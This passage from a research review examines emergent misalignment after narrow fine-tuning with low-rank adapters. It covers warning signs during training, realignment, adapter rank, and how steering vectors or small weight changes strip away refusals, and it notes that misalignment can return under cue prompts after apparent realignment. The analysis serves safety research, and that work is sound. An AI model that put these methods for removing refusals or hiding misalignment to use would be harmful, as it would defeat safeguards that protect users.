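Turner and colleagues had reported a sharp transition during training, in which the adapter's direction rotated abruptly as misalignment appeared. If this were reliable, a developer could watch the adapter's weights for a warning sign. Rao and colleagues looked for the same rotation. Writing v_t for one of the adapter's vectors at training step t, they calculated

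cos(v_{t−5} − v_t, v_{t+5} − v_t)

This equals −1 if the vector is moving in a straight line and +1 if it doubles back on itself.

In the first risky phase, the measure spiked at about step 200 for the single adapter, but Rao and colleagues found no matching change in misalignment. This mismatch is harder to assess because the behaviour curve they cite comes from the rank-32 runs, possibly by mistake. Their later phases provide better evidence. In each one, the measure rose and fell several times, whether the model was becoming more aligned or less, and the swings grew larger as training went on. A spike in this measure therefore isn't a reliable sign that a model has become misaligned.

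Zhang and colleagues found a more gradual change in behaviour. They trained adapters on several narrow datasets and compared the training loss, which measures how poorly a model predicts the example answers, with the model's average scores on unrelated questions. In most cases, misalignment grew roughly logarithmically as the loss fell. Average scores can show small changes that a cut-off at 30 hides, so this result fits the suspicion that the cut-off creates some of the apparent suddenness. In some runs, though, the loss fell very quickly and then levelled off, so misalignment could still appear early in training.

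They also varied the learning schedule on risky financial advice, looking for a model that learned the advice equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no clear case. Among the schedules they tried, alignment elsewhere depended more on how well the model learned the narrow task than on which schedule it followed.

### Whether the change is easy to reverse

Rao and colleagues trained their models on risky advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. They also ran the opposite order, starting with safe advice. Reversal initially looked easy, since as few as 40 safe examples sharply reduced misalignment, and the model with the single adapter stayed aligned even when it was trained on risky advice again.

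They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When they made each safe answer about as long as its risky counterpart, the safe phase no longer protected the model, and another round of risky advice made it misaligned again. They saw similar trends with bad medical advice, and concluded that the difference in length explained most of the apparent rapid realignment. Safe data still realigned the models, which continued to cycle between misalignment and realignment.

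It is unclear why length mattered so much. Longer answers contain more tokens, so 40 long examples provide more training than 40 short ones. The model may also have learned to write longer answers, which the judge could have scored more favourably. Either effect would make the safe phase look more powerful than its content warranted.

In other experiments, harmless data did reduce misalignment quickly or thoroughly. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, training on most sets of aligned examples brought the misalignment rate close to zero, even when the examples covered a different task from the one that had caused the misalignment. Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, argue that a model that has learned aligned behaviour relearns it faster, even after later training has weakened it. They observed this in emergent misalignment and other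 settings, but they fine-tuned all the weights, so the speed may differ for a small adapter.

A low rate of misaligned answers after realignment can also be misleading. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on insecure code and then on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. The models could look aligned on the standard questions but still give misaligned answers when the prompt resembled the coding data, such as a request for the answer as a Python string.

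Mixing the two kinds of data from the start had a similar result. When 90% of the training examples were insecure code and the rest were harmless conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions. The rate was 25.0% when the prompt asked for a Python string. GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers at most 2.1% of the time on the standard questions and 43.3% of the time with the Python string prompt.

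GPT-4.1 trained on the educational control dataset, which had seemed harmless, became misaligned when test prompts included cues from the training requests, such as a statement that the task was educational. The model behaved well without such cues, so apparent intent still matters.

These experiments used OpenAI's fine-tuning service, not rank-one adapters. But Rao and colleagues found low rates of misalignment after the safe phase using the eight standard questions, so their results don't rule out misalignment that reappears when a prompt resembles the risky financial advice.

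Like its reversal, the rate of misaligned answers is unstable. It differs between models and changes with the form of the training examples. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, cut it by about half on average by changing the format of the data while keeping the content. The rate also depends on the test questions. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports higher rates on prompts that leave more room for a plausible but harmful answer, such as an open question about a risky investment. A request to summarise a passage of mathematics leaves little room for one. A figure such as 20% therefore describes one model on one set of questions, and doesn't estimate how often that model's users would get a misaligned answer.

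### How this differs from losing refusals

The experiments that removed refusals on purpose trained on harmful requests with compliant answers, whereas emergent misalignment comes from training on ordinary requests with harmful answers. A dataset of risky financial advice contains no requests for help with a crime, so training on it does not directly teach a model to stop refusing them.

Cao and colleagues describe Betley and colleagues' later work as separating emergent misalignment from an ordinary jailbreak, since the model can still refuse direct harmful requests. The experiment by Rao and colleagues fits this distinction. It showed no strong StrongREJECT signal, and they concluded that emergent misalignment leaves a model's response to harmful requests largely unaffected.

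Yet Cao and colleagues' own measurements show that the two failures can occur together. They used LoRA to fine-tune six models on insecure code, then tested them on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT and HEx-PHI. The table gives the share of requests that received a coherent harmful answer.

| Model | StrongREJECT, before | StrongREJECT, after | HEx-PHI, before | HEx-PHI, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
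| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 0.3% | 21.7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 0.0% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 28.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 4.3% | 32.7% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 6.7% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 4.3% | 8.0% |

All four Qwen models became much more likely to help with harmful requests. Gemma and Llama changed little, and their results on StrongREJECT fell by only a few answers out of 313. Even the worst-affected model gave coherent harmful answers to only about a third of the HEx-PHI requests, whereas training aimed at removing refusals can produce near-total compliance.

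The disagreement with Rao and colleagues could come from the training data, since one group used insecure code and the other used financial advice. The models differed too, although both groups used Qwen. It's also unclear how much of the rise came from the security holes in the code, because harmless fine-tuning can weaken refusals on its own and the comparison includes no model fine-tuned on secure code. The table therefore shows that insecure-code training can weaken refusals in some models, but not that emergent misalignment is the cause.

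## How misalignment changes as the adapter's rank rises

Drake and Eberstadt found that adapters trained on insecure code caused the most misalignment at rank 1 and less at each higher rank tested, even though a lower rank gives an adapter fewer directions in which to change a model. They trained adapters of rank 1, 8, 32 and 64 on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-32B, then sampled 800 answers to the eight standard questions at each rank.

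| Rank | Misaligned, of all answers | Misaligned, of coherent prose | Insecure code | Coherent answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.4% | 15.8% | 1.4% | 79% |
| 8 | 7.4% | 10.9% | 3.2% | 86% |
| 32 | 5.1% | 6.6% | 1.4% | 92% |
| 64 | 1.3% | 3.1% | 5.4% | 93% |

The prose column matters because a model trained on code often answers ordinary questions with code, so a falling misalignment rate might only mean that the model wrote less prose. The share of prose did drop, from about 80% at rank one to about 12% at rank 64. Misalignment among the prose answers also fell, so the drop in prose doesn't fully explain the decline. But at rank 64 only 96 of the 800 answers were prose, and three of those (3.1%) were misaligned. The 95% interval for that rate is about 1% to 9%, which is clearly below the rate at rank one but not below the rate at rank 32.

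If these adapters covered every linear layer, as in the paper's other experiments, even the rank-one version had about 8 million trained parameters, and the rank-64 version had more than 500 million. The result is therefore weak evidence about what a single rank-one adapter on one matrix would do.

### Why rank 32 has two different rates

In their main comparison, Drake and Eberstadt report 3.4% misaligned answers with rank-32 adapters and 0.3% with full fine-tuning. The table gives 5.1% for rank 32, with the same model and data. The two published figures probably differ because of random seeds, which determine chance details of training such as an adapter's starting values. The 3.4% figure pools four training runs with different seeds, while the table has one run per rank. Another single run at rank 32 gave 4.75% (38 misaligned answers out of 800, compared with 41 in the table).

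Results can vary a lot between seeds. When Drake and Eberstadt later needed misaligned answers from each of their adapter runs, one run produced only one among 251 coherent prose answers, or 0.4%. They don't say whether that run started from the chat model or the pretrained-only one. The gap between 0.4% and the 6.6% in the table is larger than that between any two neighbouring ranks. I would therefore not rely on the order of the middle ranks, and I would want more runs before relying on the exact size of the fall from rank 1 to rank 64.

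The difference between adapters and full fine-tuning is much clearer. All four fully fine-tuned chat models showed almost no misalignment. The same was true of full fine-tuning from the pretrained-only Qwen2.5-32B, where the misalignment rate was 0.1%, compared with 1.8% for adapters. Training the chat model on insecure code rather than secure code raised its misalignment rate by 3.3 percentage points with adapters (95% interval 0.8 to 6.3) and by 0.2 points with full fine-tuning, which is too small to distinguish from zero.

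Drake and Eberstadt also looked for a training recipe that would make full fine-tuning cause misalignment. They varied the learning rate over a fivefold range and made up to three passes through the data, but misalignment never exceeded 1.6% of coherent prose. To check whether answers written in code were masking misalignment, they had a fully fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-32B reason step by step before answering. This raised its share of prose from 26% to about 90%, but at most 1.8% of the coherent prose was misaligned.

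### Smaller models and overt training sets

The peak at rank one disappeared in smaller models. Training Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on insecure code produced no more than about 2% misaligned answers at any tested rank. However, a single rank-one adapter trained on risky financial advice did misalign a 14-billion-parameter model, so models of that size aren't immune to small adapters.

Full fine-tuning caused misalignment when the training set was overtly harmful, although it had looked safe in the insecure-code results. Full fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers, compared with 1% after training on good medical advice. At 7B, the rate after training on bad advice was about 24%.

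Drake and Eberstadt then asked whether the difference could be explained by how explicitly harmful the training answers were. They had the answers rated for this and compared the ratings with misalignment after full fine-tuning.

| Training set | Rated explicitness | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | 38.1 | 0.1% |
| Bad medical advice | 48.0 | 21.7% |
| Risky financial advice | 53.1 | 13.9% |
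| Extreme-sports advice | 66.1 | 6.4% |

The most explicit set caused less misalignment than either of the other two advice sets, so how overt the training data is doesn't predict how much misalignment it causes. Each rate comes from one training run per starting model, though the gaps are large.

Drake and Eberstadt did not test low-rank adapters trained on bad medical advice at 32B, though their explanation predicts that these would cause broad misalignment. They therefore show misalignment falling as rank rises for only one covert dataset.

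### The capacity explanation

Drake and Eberstadt explain the pattern by how much capacity each method has to learn the task. Training on insecure code favours any change that makes the insecure answers more probable. The model can learn a dedicated solution, in which it writes insecure code when asked for code and otherwise behaves as before. It can also strengthen a persona direction it already has, which makes insecure code somewhat more likely but also affects answers on every other subject.

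On this account, a low-rank adapter has too little capacity to learn the dedicated solution, so it learns the persona as a shortcut. A higher-rank adapter can learn the dedicated solution and doesn't need the shortcut. Overt training sets are different because giving bad medical advice is already close to broad misalignment, so a model that learns to do it becomes broadly misaligned regardless of the adapter's capacity.

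To test this, they measured how fine-tuning shifted the model's average activations on a fixed set of prompts, then took the cosine between this shift and the persona direction. The cosine is 1 if the two point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. The cosine was +0.17 at rank one, +0.11 at rank 32 and +0.05 at rank 64, but −0.10 under full fine-tuning. With random directions in place of the persona direction, it was about zero.

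The order is what the explanation predicts, but the values are small. A cosine of 0.17 means that the persona direction accounts for about 3% of the squared length of the shift, so most of the change the rank-one adapters made was in other directions. The negative value also has little to do with insecure code, since full fine-tuning averaged −0.073 on insecure code and −0.065 on secure code across four seeds. The positive values are better evidence, because adapters trained on secure code stayed near zero. However, Drake and Eberstadt derived the persona direction from adapter-trained models, which may favour adapters in the comparison. Researchers also disagree about whether different training sets strengthen the same direction.

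In a second test, Drake and Eberstadt checked whether the persona is a shortcut by pushing the original model's activations slightly towards it and measuring how the training loss changed. The loss on insecure code fell, with a slope of −0.52, while a random direction had almost no effect. After full fine-tuning on insecure code, the slope was only −0.004, as if the model no longer needed the persona. But the original model's slope on secure code was −0.37, about 70% as steep. Adapters trained on secure code still caused almost no misalignment, so a negative slope evidently isn't enough for training to take the shortcut.

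The same measurement was more useful for comparing training sets. After full fine-tuning, the slope had a magnitude of 0.106 for sports advice, 0.130 for financial advice and 0.150 for medical advice, which matches the order of their misalignment rates. The order still matches when insecure code is included, and a match across all four sets would happen by chance one time in 24. These slopes come from models that had already finished training, so they can't yet be used as a forecast.

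### Weak points in the explanation

The rank-one adapter wrote very little insecure code (1.4%), though it should have written a fair amount if the persona is a shortcut to writing such code and the adapter took it. The rank-32 adapter also wrote 1.4%, with half the misalignment. Only the rank-64 adapter wrote clearly more, at 5.4%, so there is little evidence that higher ranks learned the narrow task better.

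The measure may be at fault, because it barely separates the model trained on insecure code from the one trained on secure code. At the end of full fine-tuning, the first wrote insecure code at a rate of 10.8% and the second at 9.7%, so the measure can't show which adapters had learned the task. The average security score of each model's code separated them a little better, at 32.0 against 37.2. The loss on held-out insecure code would be a more direct test, but Drake and Eberstadt don't report it by rank.

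Another concern is that 21% of the rank-one answers were incoherent, compared with 7% of the rank-64 answers. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) warn in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that the usual evaluations can confuse misalignment with a loss of ability. An answer that scores just over 50 for coherence may still be confused or rambling, and it can count as misaligned. Some of the rank-one misalignment rate may therefore reflect damage to the model. But damage alone doesn't produce misaligned answers, since one fully fine-tuned model was coherent in only 59% of its answers and gave almost no misaligned ones.

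Drake and Eberstadt found that full fine-tuning avoids the persona early in training as well as late. At the eight checkpoints they tested from one run, no more than 0.75% of answers were misaligned, even at step 11, when most answers were still prose. They also added a penalty that kept the weights close to their original values. Misalignment stayed near 1% or below, so a smaller change to the weights did not bring out the persona. But the penalty also stopped the model from writing insecure code. Because the model learned neither the task nor the shortcut, this result is little evidence of which one it would otherwise learn.

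GPT-4o is the hardest case for the explanation. Full fine-tuning on insecure code misaligns it, even though full fine-tuning supposedly leaves enough room for a dedicated solution. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesize that insecure code is closer to broad misalignment in GPT-4o than in Qwen, but they can't measure the distance inside GPT-4o. Even in Qwen, their geometric measure of distance only weakly separates medical advice from code. Unless someone can measure distance before training, the explanation can fit almost any result by assuming that a training set was near broad misalignment or far from it.

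*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* provides a loose test outside the Qwen family. In a synthetic setting with a small model, misalignment spread further from tasks the original model had learned well than from harder tasks. This fits poorly with the idea that difficulty pushes a model towards a broad shortcut, although it could fit the idea that some tasks are closer to broad misalignment than others. The experiment varied task difficulty, not adapter size, so it doesn't settle which idea is right.

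### Settings that may have changed with the rank

The ladder's adapters may have differed in strength as well as in rank. Drake and Eberstadt give the α and learning rate of their other adapters, but don't report these settings for the rank ladder, which they exclude from that description. They multiply each adapter's update by α divided by the square root of the rank. If α stayed fixed, the multiplier was eight times as large at rank one as at rank 64. If α grew in proportion to the rank, as in many experiments, the multiplier at rank one was one eighth of that at rank 64.

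The rank-one adapters shifted the average activations by 88 units, compared with about 79 for a rank-32 run in the main comparison, as inferred from the published figures. The rank-one adapters therefore made a change of at least similar size in fewer directions, which might cause more side effects whether or not a persona is involved.

Using a single learning rate for every rank wouldn't have made the comparison fair either. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) reports that the best learning rate generally falls as the rank rises. In *Can Muon Fine-tune Adam-Pretrained Models?* (2026), the best rate for ordinary LoRA training at rank 2 was ten times the best rate at rank 64 on mathematics, and about three times on code. These rates were best for ordinary performance, and nobody knows whether they would give a fair comparison of misalignment.

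*LoRA's Second Descent Extends Beyond Parameter Parity* (2026) describes a rank effect on noisy data that shrank from 0.53 to 0.16 nats, a unit of prediction error, once the experimenters chose the training settings separately for each rank. The settings therefore accounted for about 70% of the apparent effect. The task was very different from emergent misalignment, so the same proportion may not apply to insecure code.

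Drake and Eberstadt found less misalignment at higher ranks, and differences in how well the adapters learned their examples are unlikely to explain this. Higher-rank adapters usually learn their examples better. In *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters*, Prasanth K (2026) kept the multiplier constant while training Gemma-2-9B on everyday instructions, and the final training loss fell from 1.127 at rank 4 to 0.991 at rank 32. Zhang and colleagues found that misalignment usually rises as the training loss falls. Together, these results predict more misalignment at higher ranks. Better learning at low rank could still explain Drake and Eberstadt's result if the unreported settings happened to favour the low ranks.

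### Other comparisons of rank

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) measured how fine-tuning shifts chat models of seven to nine billion parameters along seven traits, including honesty and power-seeking. The main direction of the shift stayed nearly the same at adapter ranks 4, 16 and 128, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.94. In the ladder on Qwen2.5-32B, by contrast, the shift pointed less towards the persona as the rank rose.

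The amount of misbehaviour can vary even when the direction is stable. Nghiem and colleagues compared two fine-tuning runs on Llama-3.1-8B, one on insecure code and one on plausible but risky professional advice. Both moved the model about equally far along the main direction, but misalignment was 4.0% after the insecure code and 29.2% after the advice. The low rate for insecure code broadly fits what Drake and Eberstadt saw in smaller models.

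Results also differ on whether full fine-tuning shifts models in the same direction as adapters. Nghiem and colleagues, who trained on harmful advice, found nearly the same direction for both, with a cosine of at least 0.91, whereas Drake and Eberstadt found opposite signs along the persona direction. The comparison is imperfect because the first study measured seven traits and the second a single persona direction, and the models differed in size. Still, the reversal under full fine-tuning may be specific to code.

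Results from single-layer adapters trained on insecure code directly conflict with the ladder. In a close relative of the ladder's model, rank 32 generally caused more misalignment than rank 4, possibly because an adapter confined to one layer was too limited to learn much at rank 4. The ladder's trend therefore doesn't hold for every way of placing adapters, even on covert data at 32 billion parameters.

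Rao and colleagues got similar results from a single rank-one adapter and from rank-32 adapters, but they trained the rank-one adapter with twice the learning rate and a much larger multiplier. Those settings may make up for a very low rank, so the similar results don't show that rank is irrelevant.

The rank-one adapters in *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* made a model safer, so a low rank does not by itself make a model more likely to misbehave.

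### Whether smaller adapters are safer

How misalignment changes with rank depends on the training data, the model and how the adapter is trained. The best-supported finding is that training Qwen2.5-32B on insecure code causes broad misalignment with rank-32 adapters but not with full fine-tuning. The fall in misalignment from rank 1 to rank 64 is suggestive, but it needs more seeds and matched settings. I think the capacity explanation is a reasonable guess about this one model, but not yet a general rule. When the training data is overtly harmful advice, there is no good evidence that a larger adapter or full fine-tuning protects a model.

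A better experiment would tune each rank separately, use several seeds, and compare adapters that had learned the harmful examples equally well. It would also need both covert and overt training sets. The benchmark from Domingues and colleagues could help measure misalignment, because it scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately and also tracks loss of ability. They found that models with similar overall rates of misbehaviour can misbehave in very different ways, so two ranks with the same rate might not be equally dangerous. All their adapters had rank 32.

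Until someone runs such a comparison, a developer can't treat a cap on rank as protection against emergent misalignment. A strict cap might increase the misalignment a model learns from training on insecure code, and no one has shown that a looser cap helps when the training data is bad medical advice.

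## Why a change in a few directions can be enough

An adapter with perhaps twenty thousand parameters can change how a model with billions of weights answers questions on many subjects. This is partly because a small change to one layer's weights can greatly change its output for some inputs, and every later layer then acts on that output. Another reason is that some behaviours, including refusal, seem to depend on only a few directions in the model's activations. The evidence for this is fairly good for refusal and more contested for misalignment.

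### What a rank-one update does to an input

Call a rank-one adapter's row aᵀ and its column b, with the adapter's scale included in b. The adapted matrix turns an input x into

W′x = Wx + b(a·x)

The layer's output gains b multiplied by a·x, the match between the input and a.

Suppose W leaves its input unchanged, a = (0.6, 0.8), and b = (−2, 1). The table shows the results for three inputs of length 5.

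| Input x | Match a·x | Added to the output | New output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 5 | (−10, 5) | (−7, 9) |
| (5, 0) | 3 | (−6, 3) | (−1, 3) |
| (4, −3) | 0 | (0, 0) | (4, −3) |

The change to the first input is more than twice as long as the input itself, while the third input doesn't change. So a rank-one adapter can strongly affect inputs that share some feature without changing others.

The adapter can also act on nearly every prompt. A model's activations often share a large component across prompts. In one layer of Gemma-3-27B, Li and colleagues found cosine similarities of 0.95 to 0.99 between the activations for individual prompts and the average for a training set. If a points along this shared component, the match is nearly the same for every prompt, and the adapter adds nearly the same vector each time. Training could produce either kind of adapter, or something in between.

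### How later layers spread the change

Each layer of a language model adds its output to a running vector for each token, so a change at one layer is still present in later layers. Those layers are nonlinear, and they spread a change that starts in one direction into other directions.

Suppose the next step replaces negative numbers with zero, a simplified version of what happens in the feed-forward part. Without the adapter, (3, 4) and (5, 0) pass through unchanged. With the adapter, they come out as (0, 9) and (0, 3). The adapter's effect is now (−3, 5) on the first input and (−5, 3) on the second. Before this step both effects were multiples of (−2, 1), but now they point in different directions.

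The first number is now zero for both inputs. If it had indicated that a request was harmful, later layers would no longer receive that information. Attention then carries the altered information to other tokens, and each token the model writes becomes part of the input for the next one. An answer that starts by agreeing to a request will probably go on to fulfil it, so changing the first few words can determine the rest of the answer.

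### Refusal as a low-dimensional behaviour

Arditi and colleagues argued in 2024 that a single direction in a chat model's activations can largely determine whether it refuses a request. That same year, Wei and colleagues found that the weights most important for safety tend to lie in a low-rank part of the model's matrices. Both findings matter for adapters because suppressing one direction in a matrix's output is a rank-one change to that matrix. In *SKIN-DEEP*, however, the direction with the largest effect on refusals differed between models.

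In *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs*, Xue and Mirzasoleiman tested whether a low-rank change is also enough to add refusals. They used three models, with 7, 8 and 14 billion parameters, that had learned to reason at length before answering by training on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a larger reasoning model. Such training often weakens refusals. Restoring them with full fine-tuning often damages the reasoning, a problem that earlier researchers called the "safety tax".

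Xue and Mirzasoleiman trained the models on harmful requests paired with refusals, using either full fine-tuning or rank-one adapters on the feed-forward matrices. They then used Llama Guard to evaluate the models' answers to two sets of harmful requests. They measured reasoning with competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and two programming tests, sampling eight answers per question.

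Both methods made the models much safer. Full fine-tuning reduced their accuracy on the reasoning tests, but the rank-one adapters mostly preserved it. With the adapters, the 14B model lost a little accuracy on programming and the 8B model lost a little on mathematics, while the 7B model's scores rose.

The adapters didn't need to cover the whole model. In the 14B model, rank-one adapters on the up matrices alone did about as well as adapters on every feed-forward matrix, and better on the programming tests. Adapting the up matrices in only 16 middle layers, out of 48, worked nearly as well, but adapting 16 early or late layers gave a worse balance of safety and reasoning. Sixteen of these adapters have roughly 300,000 parameters in total, about one for every 50,000 weights in the model.

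Full fine-tuning on the same refusals changed the 14B model in many more directions. To measure this, Xue and Mirzasoleiman used the stable rank, which estimates how many directions a matrix is effectively spread over. For a matrix M it is

‖M‖²_F / ‖M‖²₂

Stable rank is the sum of the squared strengths of all the matrix's directions, divided by the squared strength of the strongest one. Ten equally strong directions give a stable rank of 10, and a single dominant direction gives a value close to 1. In most layers, the change from full fine-tuning had a stable rank between about 40 and 100. So the number of directions that training uses when nothing limits it is a poor guide to how many it needs.

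Two things may distort the comparison. The fully fine-tuned model often refused to answer ordinary programming questions, so some of its loss of accuracy on programming may reflect excessive refusal rather than lost ability. Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank one gave the best balance on mathematics and close to the best on science, but they scaled each adapter by a fixed α divided by its rank, so the rank-one adapters had the largest multiplier and may have differed in strength from the others.

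### The cost of excess rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman explain their results with a simplified mathematical model. In it, two matrices represent the old ability (reasoning) and the new behaviour (refusing), and they act on perpendicular sets of input directions. The model defines the intrinsic dimension of each matrix, written intdim, as its stable rank.

Let r be the adapter's rank, and let C be the error of a model that always outputs zero. If the new behaviour has a higher intrinsic dimension than the adapter's rank, the adapter can't learn it fully:

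error on the new behaviour ≥ C(1 − r / intdim(new))

If the adapter has enough rank to represent the new behaviour exactly, this error becomes negligible. Any rank beyond that is excess. Writing Δ for the excess, and ignoring a negligible term,

error on the old ability ≤ C · Δ / intdim(old)

Excess rank damages the old ability because the adapter can use it to lower the training error further. The training examples for the new behaviour contain a little noise along the directions that the old ability uses, and the old weights respond to that noise. Once the adapter has fitted the new behaviour, it can reduce the remaining error by cancelling the strongest directions of the old ability, one for each unit of excess rank. With an excess of three, the error on the old ability is at most 3% of C if the ability's intrinsic dimension is 100, but could be 60% of C if it is 5. Full fine-tuning has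 no limit on rank, and in this model it erases the old ability completely.

Simulations showed the same pattern. The new behaviour's intrinsic dimension was fixed at 1.2. When the old ability's intrinsic dimension was also 1.2, no adapter rank worked well. When it was 15.5, only a narrow range of ranks worked, and when it was 118.5, a wide range did.

This predicts that a low-rank adapter will do worse when the ability it must preserve is simple. Xue and Mirzasoleiman therefore added refusals to Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small chat model without reasoning training, and measured how well it kept its ability to follow instructions. LoRA no longer gave a good balance between safety and usefulness. They suggest that following instructions has a lower intrinsic dimension than reasoning. They didn't measure either dimension, and the chat model was also much smaller than the reasoning models, so the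 failure is consistent with the theory but doesn't confirm it.

The mathematics is the same whether the new behaviour is refusing or complying. Lermen and colleagues removed refusals from Llama 2-Chat while preserving its exam scores, much as Xue and Mirzasoleiman added refusals while preserving reasoning scores. It therefore seems easy both to add refusals and to remove them, although nobody has repeated the rank comparison for removing them.

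The theory might also help explain why refusals are fragile. If refusal is the old ability and has an intrinsic dimension near 1, a single unit of excess rank could erase most of it, even when the new training data is harmless. This explanation must be incomplete, because the larger studies of harmless fine-tuning found that most refusals usually survive.

### Steering a model without training it

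Activation steering adds a fixed vector to a model's activations as it runs. It is a stricter test of whether one direction is enough than a rank-one adapter is, because the added vector doesn't change with the input.

Cao and colleagues fine-tuned models on insecure code with LoRA, then ran each original model and its fine-tuned version on the same coding requests. At each layer, they averaged the difference between the two models' activations. They added these average vectors to the original model, stopping after the first three tokens of each answer.

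With steering at 4 of its 64 layers, Qwen3.5-27B gave coherent harmful answers to 23.3% of the StrongREJECT requests and 35.3% of the HEx-PHI requests, up from none. The rate rose in all 16 categories of harm. Steering also produced more harmful answers than fine-tuning did in the other five models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the StrongREJECT rate was 57.5% with steering and 21.7% after fine-tuning. The answers could be hundreds of tokens long, so the effect lasted long after the steering had stopped.

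Cao and colleagues call the result emergent misalignment, but they measured compliance with harmful requests. The experiment shows that a few added vectors can overcome a model's refusals. It does not show how the steered model would answer ordinary questions.

A control experiment on Qwen3.5-27B used secure code instead. Steering with the vectors from that model produced no harmful answers, and nearly all of the answers were coherent, so the effect doesn't come from adding just any fine-tuning vector. The control also supplies a comparison that was missing from the results for the six fine-tuned models:

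| Training data | StrongREJECT, fine-tuned | StrongREJECT, steered | HEx-PHI, fine-tuned | HEx-PHI, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure code | 9.9% | 0.0% | 15.0% | 0.0% |
| Insecure code | 19.8% | 23.3% | 28.7% | 35.3% |

Fine-tuning on secure code had about half the effect of fine-tuning on insecure code. Much of this model's loss of refusals after insecure-code training may therefore have little to do with the security holes. The average vector misses part of what fine-tuning does, since the secure-code vectors didn't reproduce the harmful answers of the model they came from.

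The steering results are sensitive to small choices. Moving the four steered layers down by one cut the StrongREJECT rate from 33.6% to 14.4%. In another test, the rate rose from 0.3% to 37.4% as the steering grew stronger, then fell to zero as the answers became incoherent. Even the main result is uncertain, because apparently identical settings gave 23.3% in one experiment and 33.6% in another.

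Another test suggests that a single direction is not enough. Cao and colleagues built steering vectors from the principal components of the activation differences, which are the directions along which those differences vary most from prompt to prompt. A vector built from one component produced no harmful answers, while one built from ten produced them 13.4% of the time. Using fifteen components did not raise the rate.

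But the ten components were combined into one vector at each layer, so the model still received only one direction there. The principal components also describe variation around the average difference and leave out the average itself, which was the more effective vector. The test therefore shows how many components it takes to approximate a good direction, not how many directions the behaviour needs.

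### One direction in synthetic models

*Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* reports a cleaner test in small models trained from scratch on artificial sequences. Each task has two valid answers, such as the first or the last item of a sequence. The researchers labelled one answer "aligned" and the other "misaligned". They trained a model to give the aligned answers, then briefly trained it to give the misaligned answer on one task in one domain.

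They compared the model's activations before and after this last step and extracted the main direction of the difference. When they added this direction to the aligned model at five times the average shift caused by training, the share of aligned answers fell from 96% to 23%. The share of misaligned answers rose to match, and few answers were incoherent.

Subtracting the direction from the misaligned model was much less effective. Aligned answers rose only from 55% to 64%, and misaligned ones fell from 42% to 32%. Both effects were weaker with a second artificial dataset that had more tasks and domains. Adding the direction raised misaligned answers from 22% to 44%, and subtracting it reduced them from 58% to 49%.

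So one direction was enough to induce much of the change but not to undo it. The researchers suggest that training had moved the model to a new low-error state that one direction could only partly reverse. The experiment shows how a preference between two answers can spread through a small network, but it is weaker evidence about a chat model's values because the labels are arbitrary and neither answer is harmful.

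### Different training data, different directions

If one direction controlled misalignment in general, training on different harmful datasets should move a model along that same direction. Soligo and colleagues (2025) compared models trained on different harmful datasets and found that their misalignment directions were similar, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

Li and colleagues found that this agreement depends on the choice of datasets. They trained Qwen2.5-32B and Olmo-3.1-32B, an open model from another family, on data in several formats, then extracted directions from the trained models. The table gives the average cosine across layers.

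| Model | Training sets compared | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical advice and financial advice | +0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | +0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and unpopular aesthetic preferences | +0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | +0.46 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and aesthetic preferences written as code | −0.12 |

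The Qwen results suggest that format affects the direction at least as much as content does. The datasets of bad medical advice and of a taste for out-of-tune music produced nearly the same direction, though they have little in common except that both are conversations. Rewriting the medical advice as code with the same meaning produced a direction much less like the original.

Li and colleagues then tried removing directions from the Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own misalignment direction lowered its rate of misaligned answers from 4.48% to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead raised the rate to 15.28%. This is strong evidence against using one model's direction as a general remedy. The reason the rate rose is less clear, because the comparison doesn't include a random direction, and removing some other direction might also have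 raised it.

Rewriting advice as code, or insecure code as advice, reduced the misalignment rate by 52.5% on average. Li and colleagues attribute the fall partly to the advice format being closer to the test questions. But if that were the whole explanation, rewriting insecure code as advice should have raised the rate instead of lowering it. Perhaps rewriting also made the examples less effective in some other way.

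Their broader claim is that misalignment spreads more to questions that are similar to the training data. They measured this similarity in the original model, before any harmful training, for 822 questions from real users. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, questions less similar to the training data got less harmful answers after training, with an average rank correlation of −0.73. The correlation is this strong partly because they averaged the questions in groups and chose the best layer for each model, but the pattern held at many layers. Models that were only told to behave maliciously showed no such consistent pattern, which is a reason to doubt that harmful fine-tuning just switches on a general evil persona.

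The 12 models came from full fine-tuning, but *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* provides some evidence that small adapters behave similarly. In its LoRA experiments on chat models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, misalignment spread more readily to prompts with the same task as the training data, such as giving advice, than to prompts on the same subject.

### Sufficient directions and controlling directions

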